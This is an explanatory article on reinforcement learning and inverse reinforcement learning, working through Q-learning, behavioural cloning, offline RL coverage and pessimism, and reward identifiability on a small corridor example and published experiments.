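# Inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning: why observed rewards matter, and when rewards can be inferred from imperfect demonstrations

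## Learning from rewards and inferring rewards: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards that follow its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem. The program receives no rewards, but observes how a person or another program acts and infers what reward would explain the behaviour. Engineers use RL when they can measure success, as with the score of a video game, and IRL when success is hard to measure but easy to demonstrate, as with driving, the standard example.

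An RL program can learn from clumsy or even random actions because each action comes with a reward, a number that records how well that step went. An IRL program has only the actions, so the reward it infers depends on how those actions relate to what the demonstrator (the person or program it observes) was trying to achieve.

### States, actions and rewards

Both methods usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions. At each step, the decision-maker, called the *agent*, is in a *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. The action leads to a *transition* to the next state and a *reward*, a single number that measures how good the step was.

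Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a car merging into a congested freeway. The state would include the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours, and the actions would include braking and gentle acceleration. A designer might set a reward of +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to the traffic's, and −1 for one that moves it further away. The designer would still have to add to this reward, because it doesn't account for how much room the car leaves in front and behind.

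Transitions may involve chance. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A driving state, for example, needs speeds as well as positions, because two cars in the same place at different speeds will move to different places. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Some researchers define the reward on the state alone, or on the state, action and next state.

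An agent that cared only about the next reward would often do badly. Braking costs a driver time now and may prevent a crash ten seconds later. RL therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the rewards 5, 0 and 10 give a return of 5 + 0 + 2.5 = 7.5. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 if γ = 0.9.

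A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible average return from every starting state. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, which is an optimal one unless stated otherwise. A Q-value combines the long-term consequences of an action into one number, so an agent that knows the Q-values for an optimal policy can act optimally without planning ahead, by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

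The Q-values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The worth of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, put at the centre of their account of RL. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

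The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and E is the average over possible next states, each weighted by its probability T(s′ | s, a).

Because Q appears on both sides of the equation, we can solve it by repeated substitution. We start with any guess at the Q-values, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, use the results as the new guess, and repeat. The guesses converge on the true values. This calculation requires both the reward function and the transition probabilities. An RL program that has neither can estimate Q-values from recorded steps.

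### Three tasks with different inputs

A record of behaviour can support three different learning tasks, depending on what it contains and what the learner is supposed to produce.

| Task | Input | Output | What the learner relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | (state, action, reward, next state) | a policy | The rewards measure the real goal |
| Behavioural cloning | (state, action) | a policy | The actions are worth copying |
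| Inverse reinforcement learning | (state, action), usually with a model of the environment | a reward function | A stated assumption links the demonstrator's actions to a reward |

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest of the three and does not use rewards. It treats the demonstrator's actions as correct answers and fits a policy that predicts them, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels. Its best-known weakness is drift. When a cloned driving policy makes a small error, the car ends up in a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next error is likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe how such errors accumulate until the policy is acting in situations for which it has no examples.

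IRL starts from the same pairs of states and actions, but it usually needs two further things. One is a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, defines the problem as one in which the learner has both the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert. The learner needs the dynamics because a choice reveals a preference only relative to the available alternatives. A driver who takes a long detour may like the scenery, or a bridge on the shorter route may be closed, and the learner needs a map of the other roads to tell which. In the classical version of IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner knows every transition probability exactly, though later work relaxes this.

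IRL also needs an assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward would act, because the demonstrations contain only states and actions. For example, if a chess player loses every game, a learner that assumes the player always picks the best move for their own goal must conclude that the goal is to lose. If the learner instead assumes that the player is a beginner who makes many mistakes, the same games are compatible with a wish to win. More data of the same kind would not settle which reward is correct, because the difference comes from the assumption about how the player chooses moves.

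Formally, the assumption is a function from rewards to policies, and IRL is an attempt to invert it. RL does not require this assumption because the rewards are observed. For example, when a log contains the result of each game, a bad move tends to lead to a low return, whatever the player intended.

### Where inverse reinforcement learning came from

Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory. Part of the motivation was scientific. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested that IRL could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, where rewards are hard to specify by hand.

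Two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and worked out which reward functions are consistent with it. For cases where the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, they gave one method that stores a separate reward for each state and another that handles very large or infinite sets of states by building the reward from a few components. A third method uses a limited number of observed *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions), which is closer to what an engineer would have. They also found that many rewards explain the same behaviour, a problem that has persisted in the field. As a natural heuristic, they proposed preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, though nothing in the data shows that this reward is the demonstrator's.

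In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) changed the goal to building a program that performs a task as well as an expert, with the inferred reward as a means to that end. They also weakened the assumption about the demonstrator, whom they describe as trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".

Their method describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights w that the learner does not know. Each policy π has a vector of *feature expectations*, μ(π), which gives the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The policy's expected return is w · μ(π). If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at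 most ε, whatever the weights are, as long as the weights are not too large.

The algorithm uses this fact in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Run an RL algorithm with those weights as the reward, and add the resulting policy to the collection.
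4. Repeat the search for weights, and stop when the margin is no more than ε.

IRL thus uses RL as a subroutine. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that some mixture of the policies it found performs within ε of the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the required precision. It does not depend on the number of states, which is important for a task like driving, where the states are practically endless.

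The proof does not show that the weights are right, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The proof guarantees that the program matches the expert to within ε, so if the expert drives badly, the program may drive about equally badly. Learning to do better than the expert requires more than this guarantee provides.

### Why infer a reward when copying is easier

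Behavioural cloning doesn't need a model of the environment or a theory of the demonstrator, so IRL is justified only if a reward can do something that a copied policy cannot. In defence of IRL, Abbeel and Ng say that RL as a field presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The strongest reason to infer a reward rather than copy a policy is that the reward can transfer to new situations. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some expert routes to learn from. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. A learner that infers a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point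 out that even a small change in the environment's transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after such a change, and an RL algorithm can optimise it again under the new conditions. A reward can also transfer to a learner with a different body. For example, a robot with weaker motors than its teacher may need different movements to reach the same goal.

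Another reason is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng list what a highway driver trades off, including following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the number of lane changes. They say that, although they are competent drivers, they could not confidently specify the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Helicopter flight became the well-known demonstration of using IRL instead. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used RL on the learned reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

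Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. A biologist may want to know what purpose an animal's foraging serves, and a traffic planner may want to predict where drivers will go next.

These advantages depend on inferring a good reward. A wrong reward can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and still lead to different behaviour when conditions change, which is when transfer was supposed to help. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number is little use for judging its quality, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Counting the states in which two policies differ can also mislead, because one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi describe a measure called *inverse learning error*, which is how much less return the optimal policy for the inferred reward earns than the demonstrator's policy, when both are scored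 with the true reward. Researchers can compute it only in test problems where they know the true reward.

### A corridor with four positions

A small example shows how the methods differ. Three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3, are arranged in a row, with a goal, G, to the right of cell 3. The agent has two actions, left and right, each of which moves it one position. In cell 1, a wall blocks the left action, so the agent stays where it is. The transitions are deterministic.

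| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | G | 1 |

The goal is an *absorbing* state, meaning an agent that enters it stays there and collects no further reward. The agent therefore receives the reward of 1 at most once, on entering the goal. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 10%.

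When an agent steps from cell 3 into the goal, an RL program receives the record (3, right, 1, G), where 1 is the reward. A behavioural cloning program receives only (3, right). An IRL program also receives (3, right), usually with the first three columns of the table, and has to infer the rewards in the fourth.

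## Random exploration with the rewards recorded

Suppose an agent moves through the corridor by flipping a coin at every step. An RL program can still find the best policy from a log of those steps if the log includes the rewards. The classic method is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the method finds the optimal Q-values under certain conditions, none of which requires the agent to act well.

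### How Q-learning uses one logged step

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action. Each logged step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and it changes one entry in the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the *target*, and the *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. Over many steps the chance variations cancel out, so the program works without the reward function or the transition probabilities.

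The agent's reasons for choosing an action have no effect on this calculation. Once the agent has taken action a in state s, the environment determines the reward and the next state. An expert who chooses right in cell 3 and an agent that picks right there by coin flip both produce the record (3, right, 1, G). The agent's next choice doesn't matter either, because the target uses the highest Q-value in s′. A blunder after a good move therefore doesn't lower the estimate for the good move.

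This property makes Q-learning *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. SARSA, a closely related on-policy method, differs only in its target, which uses the Q-value of the action the agent took next. On a log of coin-flip actions, SARSA therefore estimates the returns of choosing actions by coin flip, while Q-learning estimates the returns of acting optimally.

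Watkins and Dayan note that a logged step need not start in the state where the previous one ended, so a program can shuffle a log or combine logs from several agents. It can also use each step many times. In the limit, reusing the steps endlessly amounts to calculating the best policy for a world in which every action has the outcomes recorded in the log, in the same proportions.

### Solving the corridor from coin flips

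This log records eight coin flips by an agent that starts in cell 1.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | right | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | left | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | right | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | right | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | left | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | right | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | right | 1 | G |

All six combinations of cell and action appear in the log at least once. We start with every estimate at 0 and go through the log repeatedly, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. A learning rate (α) of 1 replaces the old estimate completely, which is safe here because the same action in the same cell always has the same result.

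On the first pass, steps 1 to 7 change nothing, because their rewards and all the estimates are 0. Step 8 produces the first change. The goal has a value of 0, since an agent there collects nothing more, so:

Q(3, right) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

On the second pass, step 5 leads to cell 3, where the best estimate is now 1:

Q(2, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

On the third pass, step 2 leads to cell 2, where the best estimate is now 0.9:

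Q(1, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

In the log, the agent went left after step 2, back to cell 1, but the update uses the value of going right. SARSA would have used Q(2, left), which is still 0 at this point.

| After pass | Q(1, left) | Q(1, right) | Q(2, left) | Q(2, right) | Q(3, left) | Q(3, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
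| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

The estimates now satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so further passes don't change them. Going right has the higher value in every cell, so the learned policy reaches the goal in three steps, while the agent in the log took eight.

Behavioural cloning on the same kind of data chooses each action as often as it appears in the log. In a long log of coin flips, each direction appears about half the time in every cell, so the clone also picks directions at random. Its average return from cell 1 is about 0.43, compared with 0.81 for the optimal policy. A longer log doesn't improve this return, because it only makes the clone copy the random policy more exactly.

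### Conditions for convergence

Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers worlds with chance in them, where a single observation isn't enough. It guarantees, with probability 1, that the estimates approach the optimal Q-values if:

- the rewards are bounded;
- the log contains every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum;
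- the program stores a separate estimate for each state and action.

The learning rates must stay large enough for the estimates to move away from a bad starting value, but shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit meets both requirements.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each logged step is a card in a deck, with the latest on top. To play action a in state s, the player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability α, the learning rate used for that step. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal Q-values of this game, and that the game comes to resemble the real environment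 as the deck grows. The proof uses the recorded result of each action but not the reason the action was chosen.

Infinite repetition is a strong requirement, though Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less in a world with chance. For finite logs, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of steps that Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within ε of its true value. For small ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

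1 / ( μ_min × (1 − γ)⁴ × ε² )

Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps that belong to the rarest combination of state and action. The behaviour policy, which produced the log, affects this formula only through how often it tries each action. In the corridor, suppose the agent chooses actions by coin flip and returns to cell 1 whenever it reaches the goal. It then reaches the goal once every 12 steps on average, and each of the two actions in cell 3 accounts for 1/12 of the log. Even sampling would give each of the six combinations 1/6, so coin flips need about twice as many steps as even sampling.

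### Exploration data for simulated robots

A simulated robot has far too many states for a log to contain every action in every one. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether exploration without a goal can still produce useful data there. Their procedure, ExORL, has three stages:

1. **Collect.** Nine programs explored each environment without seeing any task reward. One chose its actions uniformly at random. The other eight rewarded themselves for exploring, for example by seeking situations that they predicted badly, visiting as many different states as possible, or learning a varied set of skills. In the main experiments, each took 1 million steps.
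2. **Relabel.** The researchers chose a task and calculated its reward for every logged step. They could do this afterwards because the reward depends only on the state and action, which the log contains.
3. **Learn.** Five algorithms each learned a policy from the fixed log, which makes this *offline RL*. One was behavioural cloning. Three were designed for offline use and discourage actions unlike those in the data. The fifth, TD3, is a standard off-policy algorithm with no such safeguard. The researchers averaged results over 10 random seeds.

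Random data worked better than data from any of the eight purposeful explorers on Jaco Reach, a task in which a robot arm must reach a target. Yarats and colleagues explain that the explorers drove the arm into positions outside the workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged body, random data was much weaker than data from the three purposeful explorers that the researchers highlight. A single log from an explorer was enough to nearly solve two tasks, standing and walking, and to make good progress on running. On Cheetah Run, where another simulated body has to run fast, the learned policies fell well short of the best possible. Yarats and colleagues think this is because the explorers collected too little data from high-reward states.

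Random actions and deliberate exploration produce different kinds of data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reuses the ExORL logs, informally rates the variety of states as low in the random log and high in a log from one of the prediction-based explorers. When Yarats and colleagues varied the amount of data on Walker from 100,000 to 10 million steps, more random data gave better policies, as did more data from the other collectors.

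TD3 usually beat the three algorithms designed for offline use, while behavioural cloning failed on the exploration data. The researchers also compared an exploration log with one from an agent that had been learning to make Walker stand. Across four Walker tasks, TD3 scored 106% higher on average with the exploration log. The other log contained plenty of data about standing but little that was useful for other tasks. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with a mix of the two kinds of data, 25% of it from exploration, as with exploration data alone.

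Theorists study this separation of exploration from rewards under the name *reward-free exploration*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates its practical appeal with a robot arm that has to learn dozens of tasks. An engineer can collect one suitable log and use it for every task, instead of exploring again for each new reward.

### Coverage and pessimism

The ExORL results depend on *coverage*, which is how much of what a good policy would do also appears in the data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure it with a number called C\*. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log with that state and action. C\* is the smallest number for which

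d\*(s, a) ≤ C\* × μ(s, a)

holds for every state and action. If the optimal policy produced the log, C\* is 1. If the log leaves out something that the optimal policy does, C\* is infinite.

In the corridor, moving right from cell 3 accounts for about 30% of the optimal policy's discounted time before the goal, but only 1/12 of the steps in the coin-flip log. The ratio is about 3.6, the highest for any move, so C\* is about 3.6.

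Kumar and colleagues use C\* to limit each method's *shortfall*, the difference between the optimal policy's return and the learned policy's. They assume that no trajectory has a return above 1, as in a task with a single reward for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are:

behavioural cloning: (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline RL: √(C\*|S|H/N) + C\*|S|H/N

N is the number of logged steps and |S| is the number of states. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, so γ = 0.99 gives H = 100. Both terms for offline RL shrink towards zero as the log grows, and doubling the data offsets a doubling of C\*. The limit for cloning includes the term (C\* − 1)H/2, which stays the same however large N is.

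These formulas are upper limits, so the actual shortfall may shrink even when the limit doesn't. With H = 100, the cloning limit's fixed term reaches 1 when C\* is only 1.02, and the limit is then uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1. The corridor is better evidence that the problem is real, because a clone of the coin flipper stays about 0.38 below the optimum however long the log is.

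With perfect expert data (C\* = 1), the advantage disappears. Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method, with or without rewards, can achieve a shortfall below about |S|H/N. Cloning matches that bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

The limit for offline RL applies to an algorithm that uses *pessimism*, which means it assumes low values for actions missing from the data. Suppose the corridor log has no example of going left from cell 2, and the program's initial guess for that action is 5. No step in the log can correct the guess. The Q-learning target uses the highest value at cell 2, which is this guess, so Q(1, right) becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the learned policy turns back at cell 2 every time. A program that could still act in the corridor would try going left, get no reward and lower its estimate, but an offline program can't try the action.

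Pessimism prevents this by subtracting a penalty b(s, a) from the reward in each update. The penalty is large when the log contains few examples of an action, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. To be chosen, an action then needs both a high estimate and enough data. Starting the corridor estimates at 0 has a similar effect, since no true Q-value there is below 0. The program then finds the right policy even if the log contains no examples of going left.

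Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires every action to be tried in every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with pessimism, the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. This greatly reduces what random data must cover, because most of what a random agent might do is irrelevant to the task.

Kumar and colleagues also tested these ideas on a 10 × 10 grid, where they replaced a growing share of expert data with data from a random policy. Offline RL performed much better than cloning on the mixtures. On three simulated manipulation tasks, they then compared expert data with an equal amount of data from a deliberately noisy expert. The offline RL algorithm was CQL, which learns pessimistic Q-values. The table gives the success rates.

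| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The noisy data was better because it covered more situations, including those that follow a mistake. The noisy expert was still far more competent than a random agent, so these results are weak evidence about purely random data. Tuning also mattered, since untuned CQL did about as well as cloning on the expert data.

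### Learning from old Atari games

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) tested offline RL on a much larger collection of imperfect play. They trained five agents on each of 60 Atari games using DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, and saved everything that happened, about 50 million steps per agent. Each log runs from the agent's first clumsy attempts to its final, fairly skilled play.

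New programs then learned from these logs without playing during training. The researchers scored them on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the fully trained DQN agent gets 100%. The best method, REM, which trains on random mixtures of many Q-value estimates, had a median score of 123.8% and beat the fully trained agent on 49 of the 60 games. DQN, with a newer optimisation method and five times as many updates as the original agent, reached 111.9%. On most games, the original version of DQN, with the original number of updates, did worse when trained on the log than the agent that had produced it.

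To test weaker data, Agarwal and colleagues used only the first 20 million of the 200 million frames, recorded when the agents were still playing much worse. On most games, the offline programs beat the best policy that had contributed to this data. Training on a random 10% of the full log was enough to roughly match the fully trained agent on most of the five games tested, but performance collapsed with 1%.

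Even the early data in these logs came from agents that were learning from the score, so the logs were not random play. The researchers also reported each program's best result across repeated tests in the real game, which somewhat inflates the scores. Still, the programs had to use the recorded rewards to select and combine the better parts of their data, because they could not have beaten the policies in it by copying them.

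### Rewards that random actions rarely reach

Q-learning can spread a reward backwards through a log only if the log contains the reward. How long a random agent takes to find a reward depends on what happens after a wrong move.

In the corridor, a wrong move sets the agent back by at most one cell. An agent that chooses each move by coin flip needs N(N + 1) steps on average to reach the goal in a corridor of N cells, which is 12 steps for three cells and 420 for twenty. If every wrong move instead sent the agent back to the start, it would need N correct flips in a row. That takes 2^(N+1) − 2 steps on average, which is 14 steps for three cells and about 2.1 million for twenty.

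*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband et al., 2017) uses a similar example called deep-sea exploration. A diver descends through a grid one row at a time and reaches a treasure chest only by moving right at every step. With N rows, a diver who moves at random has a (1/2)^N chance of finding the chest on each dive. A diver who remembers which moves lead right, and experiments only in unfamiliar cells, needs at most N dives. In such a world, an agent has to use what it has already learned to decide where to explore.

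Many standard test problems are easier than this worst case. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2023) found benchmark tasks in which it is optimal to choose the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. This Q-value is the return from taking the action once and then acting randomly. In the corridor, for example, if the agent flips a coin for every move after its first, going right from cell 1 is worth about 0.47 and going left about 0.39, and right is also better in the other two cells.

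When this holds, a learner only has to find out which first moves improve a random agent's chances, and random data is well suited to that. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness to 155 such tasks. Popular RL algorithms were most likely to succeed on the tasks that could be solved by applying a few rounds of the Bellman update to the random policy's Q-values.

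### Newer tests on larger and longer tasks

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the earlier findings about coverage, but also shows that coverage isn't enough for long tasks. *TD-JEPA* (2025), which trains agents on reward-free logs and gives them a task afterwards, found the same contrast between kinds of data as Yarats and colleagues. Researchers in this area have usually relied on logs with high coverage. When trained on expert-like logs, which lack many actions, the method ran into the familiar problems of offline reinforcement learning and needed an extra term to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour.

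More exploration is not always better, though. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) studied programs that learn a model of the environment from a log. Exploration data covered more states but also contained many trajectories that were irrelevant to the task. On two hard tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with an object to pick up and place, it led to much worse policies than task-directed data did.

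How evenly the log covers a task can matter as well as how much it covers. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied tasks with symmetries, such as an arm that should reach equally well in every direction. If the log covers some directions better than others, pessimism lowers the estimates unevenly, and the policy may generalise badly. They prove that mild but uneven pessimism can do worse than excessive pessimism that respects the symmetry.

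The most serious qualification comes from Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They generated logs of up to 1 billion steps for four difficult simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual size. Scripts wandered through mazes, moved cubes to random places and pressed random buttons, so the goals were random but the movements were competent. They checked that the same scripts gave enough coverage to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects. They then tested four standard methods on the full tasks, three offline RL algorithms and a form of behavioural cloning. Even with this much data, no method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved eight cubes.

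Park and colleagues attribute this largely to errors that build up over many steps. Each Q-value estimate relies on the estimate for the next state, so an error near the goal spreads backwards, and each further step can add its own. The corridor example avoids this because a table can store every value exactly, while a neural network only approximates them. To isolate the effect, they built a "combination lock", in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The training data covered every state and action evenly, but ordinary DQN still got worse as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. A version that added up 64 logged rewards before relying on an estimate held up much better.

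That remedy gives up part of what makes Q-learning work on random data, because a target that spans several steps includes the agent's later choices, good or bad. In the coin-flip log, the agent goes right from cell 1 and then left again. The two-step target for the move right is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, but the correct value is 0.81. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short stretches of the log, which random motor commands would not provide. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can sometimes remove the information a learner needs to identify the best policy.

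## The same random actions with the rewards removed

Without its reward column, the coin-flip log from the corridor shows only which action the agent took in which cell:

(1, left), (1, right), (2, left), (1, right), (2, right), (3, left), (2, right), (3, right)

Suppose an IRL program is given this list, the layout of the corridor, the discount factor of 0.9, and the fact that the agent collects nothing more after reaching the goal. It has to infer six rewards, one for each action in each cell. Under the usual assumptions about how agents choose, it infers from a long log of this kind that the agent has no preference about where it goes. If the program allows for the possibility that the choices are unrelated to the reward, it learns nothing about the reward.

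### Which rewards fit optimal behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave an exact test for whether a reward fits optimal behaviour. For rewards that depend only on the state, and a policy that always takes action a₁, the reward fits if and only if, for every other action a:

(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R is the return from each state under the observed policy. The test therefore requires the observed action to lead to next states whose average return is at least as high as for any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that starts from the Bellman equation. A reward that depends only on the state is the same for every action, so only the next states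 can make one action better than another.

When rewards also depend on the action, a reward function passes the test if the observed action has the highest Q-value in every cell. For an agent that always goes right in the corridor, this gives three inequalities, one per cell, for six unknown rewards. The true reward and twice the true reward both pass. A reward of −1 for every step also passes, because going right reaches the goal soonest and so minimizes the total penalty. A reward of 1 for every move right fails, even though it rewards exactly what the agent does, because an agent could collect more reward by endlessly stepping back from cell 3 and moving right again.

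A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because every action then has a Q-value of zero. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this remains true however many environments the learner observes. They add that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise a zero reward without making mistakes in other cases, because an agent with zero reward may act exactly as an agent with a real goal would. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward varies between states.

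Ng and Russell narrow the choice by preferring rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than others. Their method also penalises large rewards, which pushes most of them to zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. The method can produce a sensible answer for an agent that always goes right. For a coin flipper, any reward that fits must make all actions equally good, so only the penalty affects the result, which is a reward of zero everywhere.

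### When every action is optimal

The coin flipper takes both actions in every cell. If it acts optimally, both actions must be optimal, so they must have the same Q-value. Call this shared value V(s). The Bellman equation then gives V(s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for every action, or:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Conversely, for any choice of V, the formula gives a reward under which all actions are equally good, because each action's immediate reward exactly offsets the difference in the value of where it leads. These rewards form the *feasible reward set*, the set of all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumption about the demonstrator.

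In the corridor, V(G) is 0 because the agent collects no reward after reaching the goal. The other three values can be chosen freely. The table compares the formula with the true reward and with an example in which V(3) = 2 and the other values are 0.

| State | Action | Feasible reward | Example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.1 × V(1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | right | V(1) − 0.9 × V(2) | 0 | 0 |
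| 2 | left | V(2) − 0.9 × V(1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | V(2) − 0.9 × V(3) | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | left | V(3) − 0.9 × V(2) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | V(3) | 2 | 1 |

In the example, the agent receives a reward of −1.8 when it enters cell 3 and a reward of 2 when it leaves, in either direction. Discounted by one step, the reward of 2 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the time of entry, so the two rewards cancel.

The true reward is not in the feasible set. To match it, the first row requires V(1) = 0, the second then requires V(2) = 0, and the fourth then requires V(3) = 0, but the last row requires V(3) = 1. We should expect this contradiction, because under the true reward going right from cell 3 is worth 1 and going left is worth only 0.81.

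The argument assumes that the agent receives zero reward after it reaches the goal. If V(G) could be −1.11, the formula would reproduce all six true rewards. But the agent would then receive −0.11 for every step it spent in the goal, forever, and the discounted sum of those rewards would cancel the reward of 1 for arriving.

If the reward depends only on the cell, as in Ng and Russell's formula, the two rewards in each cell must be equal. This forces all three values to 0, so the feasible set shrinks to just the zero reward.

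Optimal behaviour usually doesn't determine how the demonstrator would rank the policies it didn't follow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note an exception when every action is optimal in every state, because all policies must then have the same return. A learner that assumes optimality therefore infers from random behaviour that all policies have the same return, which is false in the corridor.

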